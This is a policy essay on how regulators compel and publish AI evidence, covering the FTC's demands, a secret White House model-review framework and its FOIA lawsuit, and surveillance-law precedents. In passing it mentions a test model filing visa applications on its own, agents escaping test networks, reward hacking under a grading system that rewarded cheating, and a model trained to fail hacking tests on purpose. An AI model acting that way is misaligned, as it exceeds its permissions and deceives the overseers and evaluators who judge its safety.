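A company that receives a civil investigative demand from the FTC also gets a copy of the resolution authorizing it. Under the FTC's rules, that copy is enough to notify the company of the investigation's purpose. The FTC announced its 2023 resolution on AI, so anyone can read the general purpose it would give a developer. It does not normally publish a resolution aimed at a single company, since that would reveal the investigation.

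The same rules generally keep investigations non-public, though staff may tell witnesses and other outsiders about one if this helps the investigation. The agency may also confirm an investigation, as it did in October with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it did not release those demands.

A demand usually becomes public only if the company objects to it. The company has 20 days to petition the Commission to limit or cancel the demand, or less if the evidence is due sooner, although the agency can extend the deadline. The petition and the Commission's ruling then go on the public record, except for passages that qualify for confidential treatment. Companies often attach the demand to the petition, which makes its questions public too.

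In August 2022, Amazon petitioned the US Federal Trade Commission against demands in an investigation of how the company signed customers up to Prime. The petition made public that the Commission wanted sworn testimony from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the company considered this harassment. The Commission largely rejected the petition the next month and published its reasons.

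Oddly, this rule lets the public examine the grounds of a demand only if the company contests it, however broad the demand is. The published rulings still help later recipients see which objections the Commission takes seriously.

The evidence itself has much stronger protection. Section 21 of the FTC Act exempts material that companies produce under compulsion from freedom-of-information requests, and the agency generally cannot show it to outsiders without the company's consent. The agency can, however, use the material in legal proceedings and share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality. It cannot use section 21 to withhold the material from a committee of Congress, although it must tell the company if a committee requests anything marked confidential. After January, a committee could therefore obtain what OpenAI gave the FTC and, in principle, vote to publish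 it.

If the FTC sues or settles, the public can read what it alleges the company did. If it drops the matter, it sometimes publishes a closing letter but often publishes nothing.

The agency is more open about study orders under section 6(b). When it announced its AI orders in 2024 and 2025, it named the recipients and described the questions. Naming a company does less damage in these cases because a study order doesn't imply that the company is suspected of wrongdoing.

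### A voluntary framework with secret rules

The White House has published much less about its new source of evidence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for access to the most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials also had to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

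Testing may give the government information beyond the test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that companies taking part in the testing could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and adversarial tests. It also noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model", so developers could not tell from the order whether their models would qualify.

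The order cites no statute as its authority for the framework, and opens only with the usual formula about the Constitution and the laws of the United States. President Biden's 2023 order used the same formula but cited the Defense Production Act where it required companies to report. The omission is defensible, because officials need no special power to make a request, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

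Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which gave developers a reason to doubt that the arrangement was voluntary. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the framework, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and no one had used that export-control authority to control access to an AI model before. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens only, so it switched off both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

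The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department cited claims that users could override Fable's safeguards. It also notes that Anthropic had already shown the model to the government and worked with officials to reduce the risks. The firm concludes that a developer now runs a significant risk by staying out of the framework. That doesn't quite follow, since cooperation had not spared Anthropic, but few companies will want to refuse without knowing how officials would respond.

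The administration said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. According to the complaint, an official acknowledged on 3 August that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House would not disclose who had seen the text or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

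The next day officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the text would stay private, according to Semafor. Some people in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September more than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the briefings had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

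Open-source developers may have been left out for an innocent reason. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code is not public. But that would not explain why a small company that keeps its code private, and may one day have to decide whether to take part, was also left out.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists much of what is still unpublished, including the capabilities that bring a model under review, the grounds for extending a review, the criteria for choosing the organisations with early access, and the outcomes. She points out that the United States has for decades published technical thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The government could publish criteria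 for AI models on similar terms, though a dangerous hacking ability is harder to describe than the length of a key.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the US AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September. The White House science office then released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted and could learn little from them except that two senior technology officials had joined the discussions.

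On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the terms for companies in GOLD EAGLE (a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities), and the legal authority for both schemes.

The government refused all four on 30 October, though The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a May draft of an executive order on AI security, which includes a discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department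 office that advises the executive on its powers. Officials had therefore discussed their authority in writing, but the public cannot read their conclusions.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework itself. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice.

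The claim that the document is classified is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The official may have been wrong, the document may quote a classified threshold, or someone may have classified it later. But an agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, and seven pages of procedure probably contain at least one such part.

Exemption 5 looks weak too, because it normally covers drafts and advice, not a policy the government has adopted. It is weaker still for a document that officials have given to outside companies, so it may matter whether the companies received the text in August or only heard it described. The judge can read the pages in private before deciding.

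The text was still secret on 6 November, and there is no public sign that the White House has released it since.

The Commerce Department's testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In September 2025 it had published a detailed evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly ordered the centre to stop issuing public reports within days of the June order. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

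### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names its leaders, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the announcement did not indicate what authority the group would have.

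Later that month the Force said in a statement to Axios that AI companies had to report incidents and repair the damage. It called this a mandatory national security duty. In one recent case, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

No official appears to have cited a statute or a penalty for this duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Axios report, notes that it specified no way of monitoring compliance and no sanctions. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that on 17 October Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not already mandatory.

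Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, came closest to naming a legal basis for holding developers accountable. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws can make a company pay for harm, but they generally do not require it to tell the federal government when an agent misbehaves.

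The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations, which may lead to a legal duty. Until then, the White House is using agreements with companies. On 3 December it announced dates for carrying out the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. As CNA summarises it, the announcement contains no legal duty to report incidents.

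An incident report to the Force is therefore not compelled disclosure, even if Ferguson's powers at the FTC give companies a reason to comply. The Force made its demand in public but has not identified any authority for it. The FTC does publish its authority, though it usually keeps its demands secret.

### Two precedents from surveillance law

Intelligence agencies also compel companies to hand over evidence. They have a stronger case for secrecy than most regulators, but they still have to publish some of the grounds for their demands.

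In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves many of these demands in secret. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order that required a unit of the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. The statute behind the order was public, and let the government demand records "relevant" to an investigation. But the court had secretly accepted that practically everyone's call records were relevant, reasoning that investigators needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered.

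Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The director of national intelligence must now review every opinion of the court that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and publish as much of it as practicable, redacted if necessary. If national security requires withholding the whole opinion, the attorney general must publish a summary of the interpretation instead. In 2024 Congress added a 180-day deadline for each review.

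In a 2022 dispute, the US government wanted a company's help with surveillance under a law that covers providers of electronic communication services, and the company objected that it was not one. The court agreed with the company, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The government published the judges' reading of the law's definition of a provider but redacted the company's name and the kind of service it offered. Congress widened the definition in 2024. Legislators could respond to the ruling because they knew how the judges had read the law, but the public debated the change without official confirmation of what kind of company it was meant to cover.

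The 2015 duty covers only what these courts decide, not the reasons for a particular demand, the evidence, or a legal opinion that officials write for themselves. For example, it would not cover the White House's discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel.

The British precedent concerns whether the public may know that a case exists. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to hand over data when the authorities ask. The company may not reveal the notice without permission. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice requiring access to encrypted files in iCloud, its online storage service. That month Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new British users. It also brought a case against the home secretary in the Investigatory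 Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

On 7 April 2025 the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the "bare details" of the case secret, including the names of the parties. The judges did not accept that publishing these details would harm national security, and thought it would be extraordinary to hold a hearing without telling the public it had taken place. In their published judgment, they confirmed that Apple was challenging the home secretary over her power to issue such notices, but neither confirmed nor denied the press reports. The contents of any notice, and the government's reasons for it, stayed secret.

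The tribunal later planned to hear the case on assumed facts. The lawyers would argue over whether a notice of a certain kind would be lawful, and the government would not have to admit that it had sent one. In this way, a court can rule in public on the legal authority for a demand while the demand remains officially secret.

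## Whether the grounds should be published

A developer that receives a demand usually learns at least some of its grounds, so the dispute over publication is about whether the grounds should be available to everyone else, including other developers, researchers, customers and voters. Advocates of publication make several arguments, which do not all support publishing the same things.

### Rules that people cannot read

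The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller invented a king called Rex who keeps failing to make law. At one point Rex writes a code and decides cases by it, but he keeps its contents a state secret, which his subjects resent. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explains that Rex fails in eight ways, each of which points to something laws need. The secret code lacks promulgation, which in Fuller's *The Morality of Law* means that a government must make its rules known to the people they bind.

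The argument for publication is that a rule can guide only people who know about it, and that it is unfair to punish someone for breaking a rule they had no way of knowing. Suppose a regulator privately decided that developers must keep their agents' logs for a year. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days could have complied only by luck, so fining it would be unfair. Fuller also doubted that a system of secret rules is law, but the argument does not depend on that claim, because enforcing a secret rule can be unfair even if the rule is legally valid.

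Telling each developer the criteria in private is a poor substitute for publishing them. In *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, Celano imagines a government that sends each citizen the law in a sealed envelope, so that everyone knows the rules but nobody knows what the others received. He thinks this is not enough, because people often have good reason to follow a rule only if they expect others to follow it too. Similarly, a developer that delays a model for extra safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, and it will delay more willingly if it knows that the rival has the same duty.

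Celano also notes that a right to know what a rule requires is much weaker than a right to a justification one can accept. Fuller's argument therefore supports publishing the legal authority and general criteria for demands, but gives little support to publishing a regulator's reasons for picking a particular company.

Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, similarly distinguishes general rules from orders in particular cases. He counts as law any general rule that officials treat as binding on themselves, even if it exists only in an internal memo. The criteria for deciding which AI models fall under the White House framework would qualify, while an order to one company to hand over its logs would not. He observes that Americans accept that a judge may issue a particular search warrant in secret, but would find secret rules about searches intolerable.

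Officials can reply that publishing the criteria may reveal a weakness or a classified method. If a regulator announced that it examines any model that can break into a specific hospital software product, readers would learn which software to attack. Manes notes that even Fuller accepted that "grim necessity" might sometimes justify keeping a law secret.

The danger usually comes from the details, however. For years the US government classified its rules for handling Americans' messages collected while spying on foreigners. The redacted versions it released after the Snowden leaks showed how the rules protected Americans but not whom the agencies were watching. A regulator could likewise announce that it examines models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without human help, but keep the list of software and the pass mark secret.

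De Mooy would publish the categories of capability, the standard of evidence and the procedure, and leave some technical details classified. She also wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. That is harder, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its training is over. A threshold for computing power would make the prediction possible, but she considers computing power a poor measure of risk.

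### Reasons that outsiders can criticise

Immanuel Kant held that a political action is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is a thought experiment, which an official could carry out without telling anyone. But it also quotes the philosopher David Luban, who suggests in effect that officials will more reliably choose principles that pass the test if they face actual publicity.

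Luban's suggestion assumes that outsiders notice mistakes that officials miss, and that officials reason more carefully when they expect this. The history of the American phone records programme provides good evidence for the first assumption. Manes describes how, after the 2013 leak, computer scientists showed that analysts could probably review the calling histories of millions of people, although the government had marked only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. Lawyers raised constitutional objections that the secret court had apparently never considered, and Congress then narrowed the law.

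Publication could improve demands for AI evidence in a similar way, especially demands that are too narrow. If a regulator demanded an agent's transcripts and explained publicly that it wanted to find out how the agent had left its test network, an engineer at another company might point out that the network's traffic records would show this better.

Publishing the grounds for a demand can reveal confidential information, because good reasons are specific and regulators often take the specifics from a company's confidential files. For example, the best reason for demanding a developer's training records may be that its last report described a grading system that gave agents full marks for cheating. A regulator that had to publish this reason would be tempted to make it vaguer, and the developer might then receive reasons too vague for a court to review. In the United States, the government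 might also have to compensate the owner of a trade secret it published.

The regulator can avoid most of this by writing two versions, a full one for the developer and an edited one for the public. An investor writing in the Indian newspaper Financial Express suggests a useful test of whether a cut protects technical details or only spares the company embarrassment. The exact design of the grading system may well be a trade secret, but the fact that it rewarded cheating is mainly embarrassing, so the public version should normally include it.

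### Demands with a hidden motive

A retaliatory demand can look reasonable on its own. Suppose five developers report similar escapes, and only the one that criticised the president receives a 50-page demand. That company cannot easily prove unequal treatment, because it does not know what the other four received. If the regulator publishes its criteria and the names of recipients, outsiders can compare how it treated each developer. Publishing the reasons for a demand helps less, because an official with a grudge can usually give plausible ones.

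Philosophers also give a more general argument for expecting reasons from regulators. Gowder's *The Rule of Law and Equality* applies the principles of the rule of law directly to officials who use coercive force on people, and only indirectly to legislators, who need not be able to give their reasons for a general law. A regulator that threatens one company with a fine is much like those officials. But this argument shows only that the regulator owes the company reasons, and the case for also giving them to the public depends on the need to compare.

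However, naming a company can do it great harm before anyone has found it at fault. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives the expected valuation as $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A 1 percent fall from the lower figure would be $15 billion, more than most regulators could impose as a fine. An official could also use publication to retaliate against a company, by announcing an investigation and then letting it lapse.

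But secrecy does not reliably prevent the harm. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the FTC's demands the day after the agency sent them, and the agency confirmed them but added little. Investors therefore knew that Anthropic was under investigation but could not tell how serious the suspicion was. Once a demand has leaked, the company would probably be better off if the agency briefly stated the demand's purpose and said that it had not found a violation.

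### What other developers can learn

Publishing a demand sent to one company can show the others what the regulator expects. If the European Commission published its November question about how many incidents had happened in Europe, every developer could start recording where its agents' targets are, and later answers would probably be better. This argument assumes the regulator wants compliance more than it wants to catch violators. Publication would help small developers most, because they are less likely to hear about the questions from well-connected lawyers. Stan makes a similar point about the White House framework, whose contents only the large companies know.

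The usual objection to publication is that developers will prepare for the test. If a regulator published the 500 hacking tasks it uses to judge a model, a developer could train the model to fail them and look harmless. Manes discusses the same worry about the rules tax officials use to choose whom to audit. He replies that large American police departments publish their rules on the use of force, although a suspect could exploit them. In his view, secrecy is justified only if disclosure would threaten officials' ability to do their job at all, rather than make it a little harder.

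Regulators can decide whether to publish a criterion for AI developers by asking whether preparing for it would also make their models safer. A developer prepares for a requirement to keep complete logs of every agent with internet access by complying with it. But if a developer can prepare for a particular scenario that tests whether a model lies, the result is no longer good evidence of whether it does. A regulator can therefore announce that it tests for deception, but should keep the scenarios secret.

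The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended secrecy more radically. He thought that some actions, such as lying, are right only if they remain rare, and that openly permitting them would make them common. His reasoning also applies to a regulator's decisions about what to examine. An office with few staff might sensibly decide not to examine small models this year. If it announced this, developers could move their riskiest experiments to small models, and the decision would no longer be sensible.

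Sidgwick would also have concealed the fact that officials keep such secrets, but a regulator does not need to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agencies that refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists can defend this practice in public if they have a general rule for it, people can debate the permitted grounds, and someone checks how the agencies use them. A regulator could likewise announce that it selects some developers for examination by a method it will not disclose.

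### Whether the regulator is doing its work

Regulators can also fail by doing too little, and the companies they oversee will not complain when they do. Voters and legislators can notice this failure only if they know roughly how many demands the regulator sends, how long the answers take and what happens afterwards. For example, Britain's Information Commission made enquiries about rogue agents in 2026, but the public cannot tell whether it used its legal powers.

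The recipient of a demand already knows about it, but publishing the grounds could alert others, such as a contractor whose records the regulator wants next. The reasons might also identify a whistleblower or reveal how little the regulator knows. In the Stanford entry's example, police who announced the date of a raid on the local mafia would find that everyone had left. The need for secrecy doesn't make the raid unjust, and the police can talk about it freely afterward. The public can judge a regulator's work nearly as well a year later, but by then it may be too late to prevent the damage that a passive regulator has allowed.

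Manes notes that officials may also want secrecy because they fear the public will misunderstand a good policy and force them to abandon it, though they rarely admit this. For example, a regulator might worry that people would panic if they learned how often AI agents escape. This fear is sometimes reasonable, but accepting it as grounds for secrecy would justify hiding nearly any unpopular policy and would leave officials as the only judges of whether the public has misunderstood.

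### What the objections leave open

These objections give officials little reason to hide the legal authority for a demand. Citing a section of a statute doesn't reveal a weakness, trade secret or suspect. If it reveals that officials read the statute more broadly than expected, as US officials did with phone records, that is a reason to publish their interpretation.

Publishing general criteria may reveal regulators' methods or help developers cheat, but officials can usually deal with both problems by publishing the criteria in less detail. The risks of damaging reputations, alerting suspects and exposing trade secrets come almost entirely from publishing the reasons for a particular demand or the evidence itself.

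Manes offers five questions for judging a secret rule: how much it affects people outside government, how new or unforeseeable it is, how general the published version is, how long the secrecy will last, and how few people know the secret. Secret criteria for reviewing every advanced model do badly on most of these, since they affect a whole industry, have little precedent, and may stay secret indefinitely. A regulator that acts under a well-known statute and keeps its reasons for one demand secret for 90 days does much better.

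### Three invented demands

Suppose a regulator sends three demands to AI developers. The first is a routine request for the technical file on a new model, which the regulator makes after every release. The second is for logs, due within 48 hours, after an AI agent left its test environment and entered the network of a company that supplies hospitals. The third is based on classified intelligence. A message intercepted abroad suggests that someone inside a developer is copying a model's weights for a foreign government, so the regulator demands six months of staff access records.

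| Demand | Publish at once | Publish later | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine documentation | Authority, criteria, text of the request, recipient's name | Whether the developer answered on time; general findings | Trade secrets in the file |
| Break-in | Authority, criteria, developer's name, purpose of the demand, signs of intrusion that others can look for | Full reasons and findings, including how the agent got in, after the owner has fixed the flaw | Passwords, patients' data, attack code that still works elsewhere |
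| Classified intelligence | Authority, general criteria, who reviews such demands | The demand's existence, in periodic statistics; the developer's name and the purpose, after the operation ends | The source, and the interception method while agencies still use it |

Routine requests are easy to publish because every developer gets the same one, so naming a recipient suggests nothing about its conduct. The one complication is a request about an unannounced model. Publishing it would reveal the developer's commercial plans, so the regulator should wait until the model is released.

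The need to act quickly after the break-in is a reason for openness as well as for some secrecy. The agent may have entered other systems whose owners have not noticed, as Services Australia failed to notice the intrusion into the Medicare portal. The regulator can privately warn the victims it knows about, but only a public notice will reach the others. Naming the developer is also easier to justify here than in an ordinary investigation, if the logs show or the company has confirmed whose agent it was. The notice would then report an established event, and it should add that the regulator has not yet decided whether anyone broke the law. If the regulator heard of the break-in from an employee, it should leave that person out of the public reasons and the version it sends to the company.

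Even a demand based on intelligence needs no secret law, because a spy learns little from a statute that lets a regulator ask for access records. Deciding what to tell the developer is harder. If the regulator explains its suspicion to management, the spy may hear of it, but if it says only that it is checking security, the company cannot argue that six months of records is too much. The regulator could tell one or two employees who hold a security clearance, but they might then be unable to explain to colleagues why the company should comply without contesting the demand. There are also so few frontier developers that publishing a figure of one intelligence-based demand in a year would lead people to guess which developer received it, so a range, or a total for several years, would be safer.

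### Compromises and their weaknesses

A regulator can publish a summary and put the sensitive material in a secret annex. But the official who writes the summary also decides what goes into the annex, and readers can't tell whether the summary is fair. The column in Financial Express suggests a remedy for a similar problem with outside evaluators' reports. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold, and the public version would give the reasons for each redaction. For disclosure demands, it would also help to bar officials from putting general criteria in the annex, where they would become secret rules.

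Delayed publication suits reasons that are sensitive only during an investigation. But a company that has suffered a retaliatory demand gains little from seeing the proof two years later, and officials tend to find justifications for extending a delay. De Mooy proposes a useful default for government reviews of models, under which the developer may release the model when the time limit expires unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. Publication could work similarly, with the agency publishing its reasons on a fixed date unless someone outside it approved an extension.

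Aggregate statistics reveal the least about any company. De Mooy proposes that the government report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would show whether a regulator had stopped using its powers or had begun to use them much more often. They would not show whether it used them well, since an agency that sent 30 demands would report the same number whether it was investigating carefully or doing favours for a developer's rival.

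Someone with a security clearance, such as a judge or an advocate whose job is to argue against the regulator, can also examine the full reasons on behalf of everyone who cannot. Manes points out that judges who hear only the government miss opposing arguments and the help of outside experts. A cleared advocate supplies some of that opposition, but in the British system generally cannot discuss the case with the client after seeing the secret material. That would be a serious handicap in a dispute over AI evidence, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who could show that the regulator had misread a log. Review should still work better here than it has in surveillance cases, because a developer that receives a demand can prove that it was affected. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the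 plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

Finally, the regulator can report in confidence to a committee of the legislature. Its members are elected and can change the law, which seems to answer the democratic objection to secrecy, but the phone records programme is a discouraging precedent. By 2011 the Justice Department appears to have let members of Congress read its secret interpretation of the law, but only in a secure room and often without expert staff, and few went. Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the law's original sponsors, later said he would not have voted to renew it that year if he had known how the government was using it. Senators who did know could warn their colleagues only through vague hypothetical examples, and in 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment on publishing the secret court's significant opinions. Similar provisions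 passed with support from both parties in 2015, after the leaks. Members who know a secret but cannot mention it have trouble winning votes, and the public gives them no credit for trying. An unclassified summary for the whole legislature, which De Mooy also recommends, would at least give them material they could quote.

All five compromises depend on officials producing the summary, statistics or report on time. De Mooy proposes that an agency that fails to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and that if it keeps missing deadlines, its review programme should lapse unless Congress renews it. Letting the whole power to compel disclosure lapse would be too severe, because developers would benefit from the regulator's neglect. The legislature could instead suspend the agency's right to keep its reasons secret, so that if it failed to publish a summary on time, it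 would have to publish the full reasons with only trade secrets and classified passages removed.
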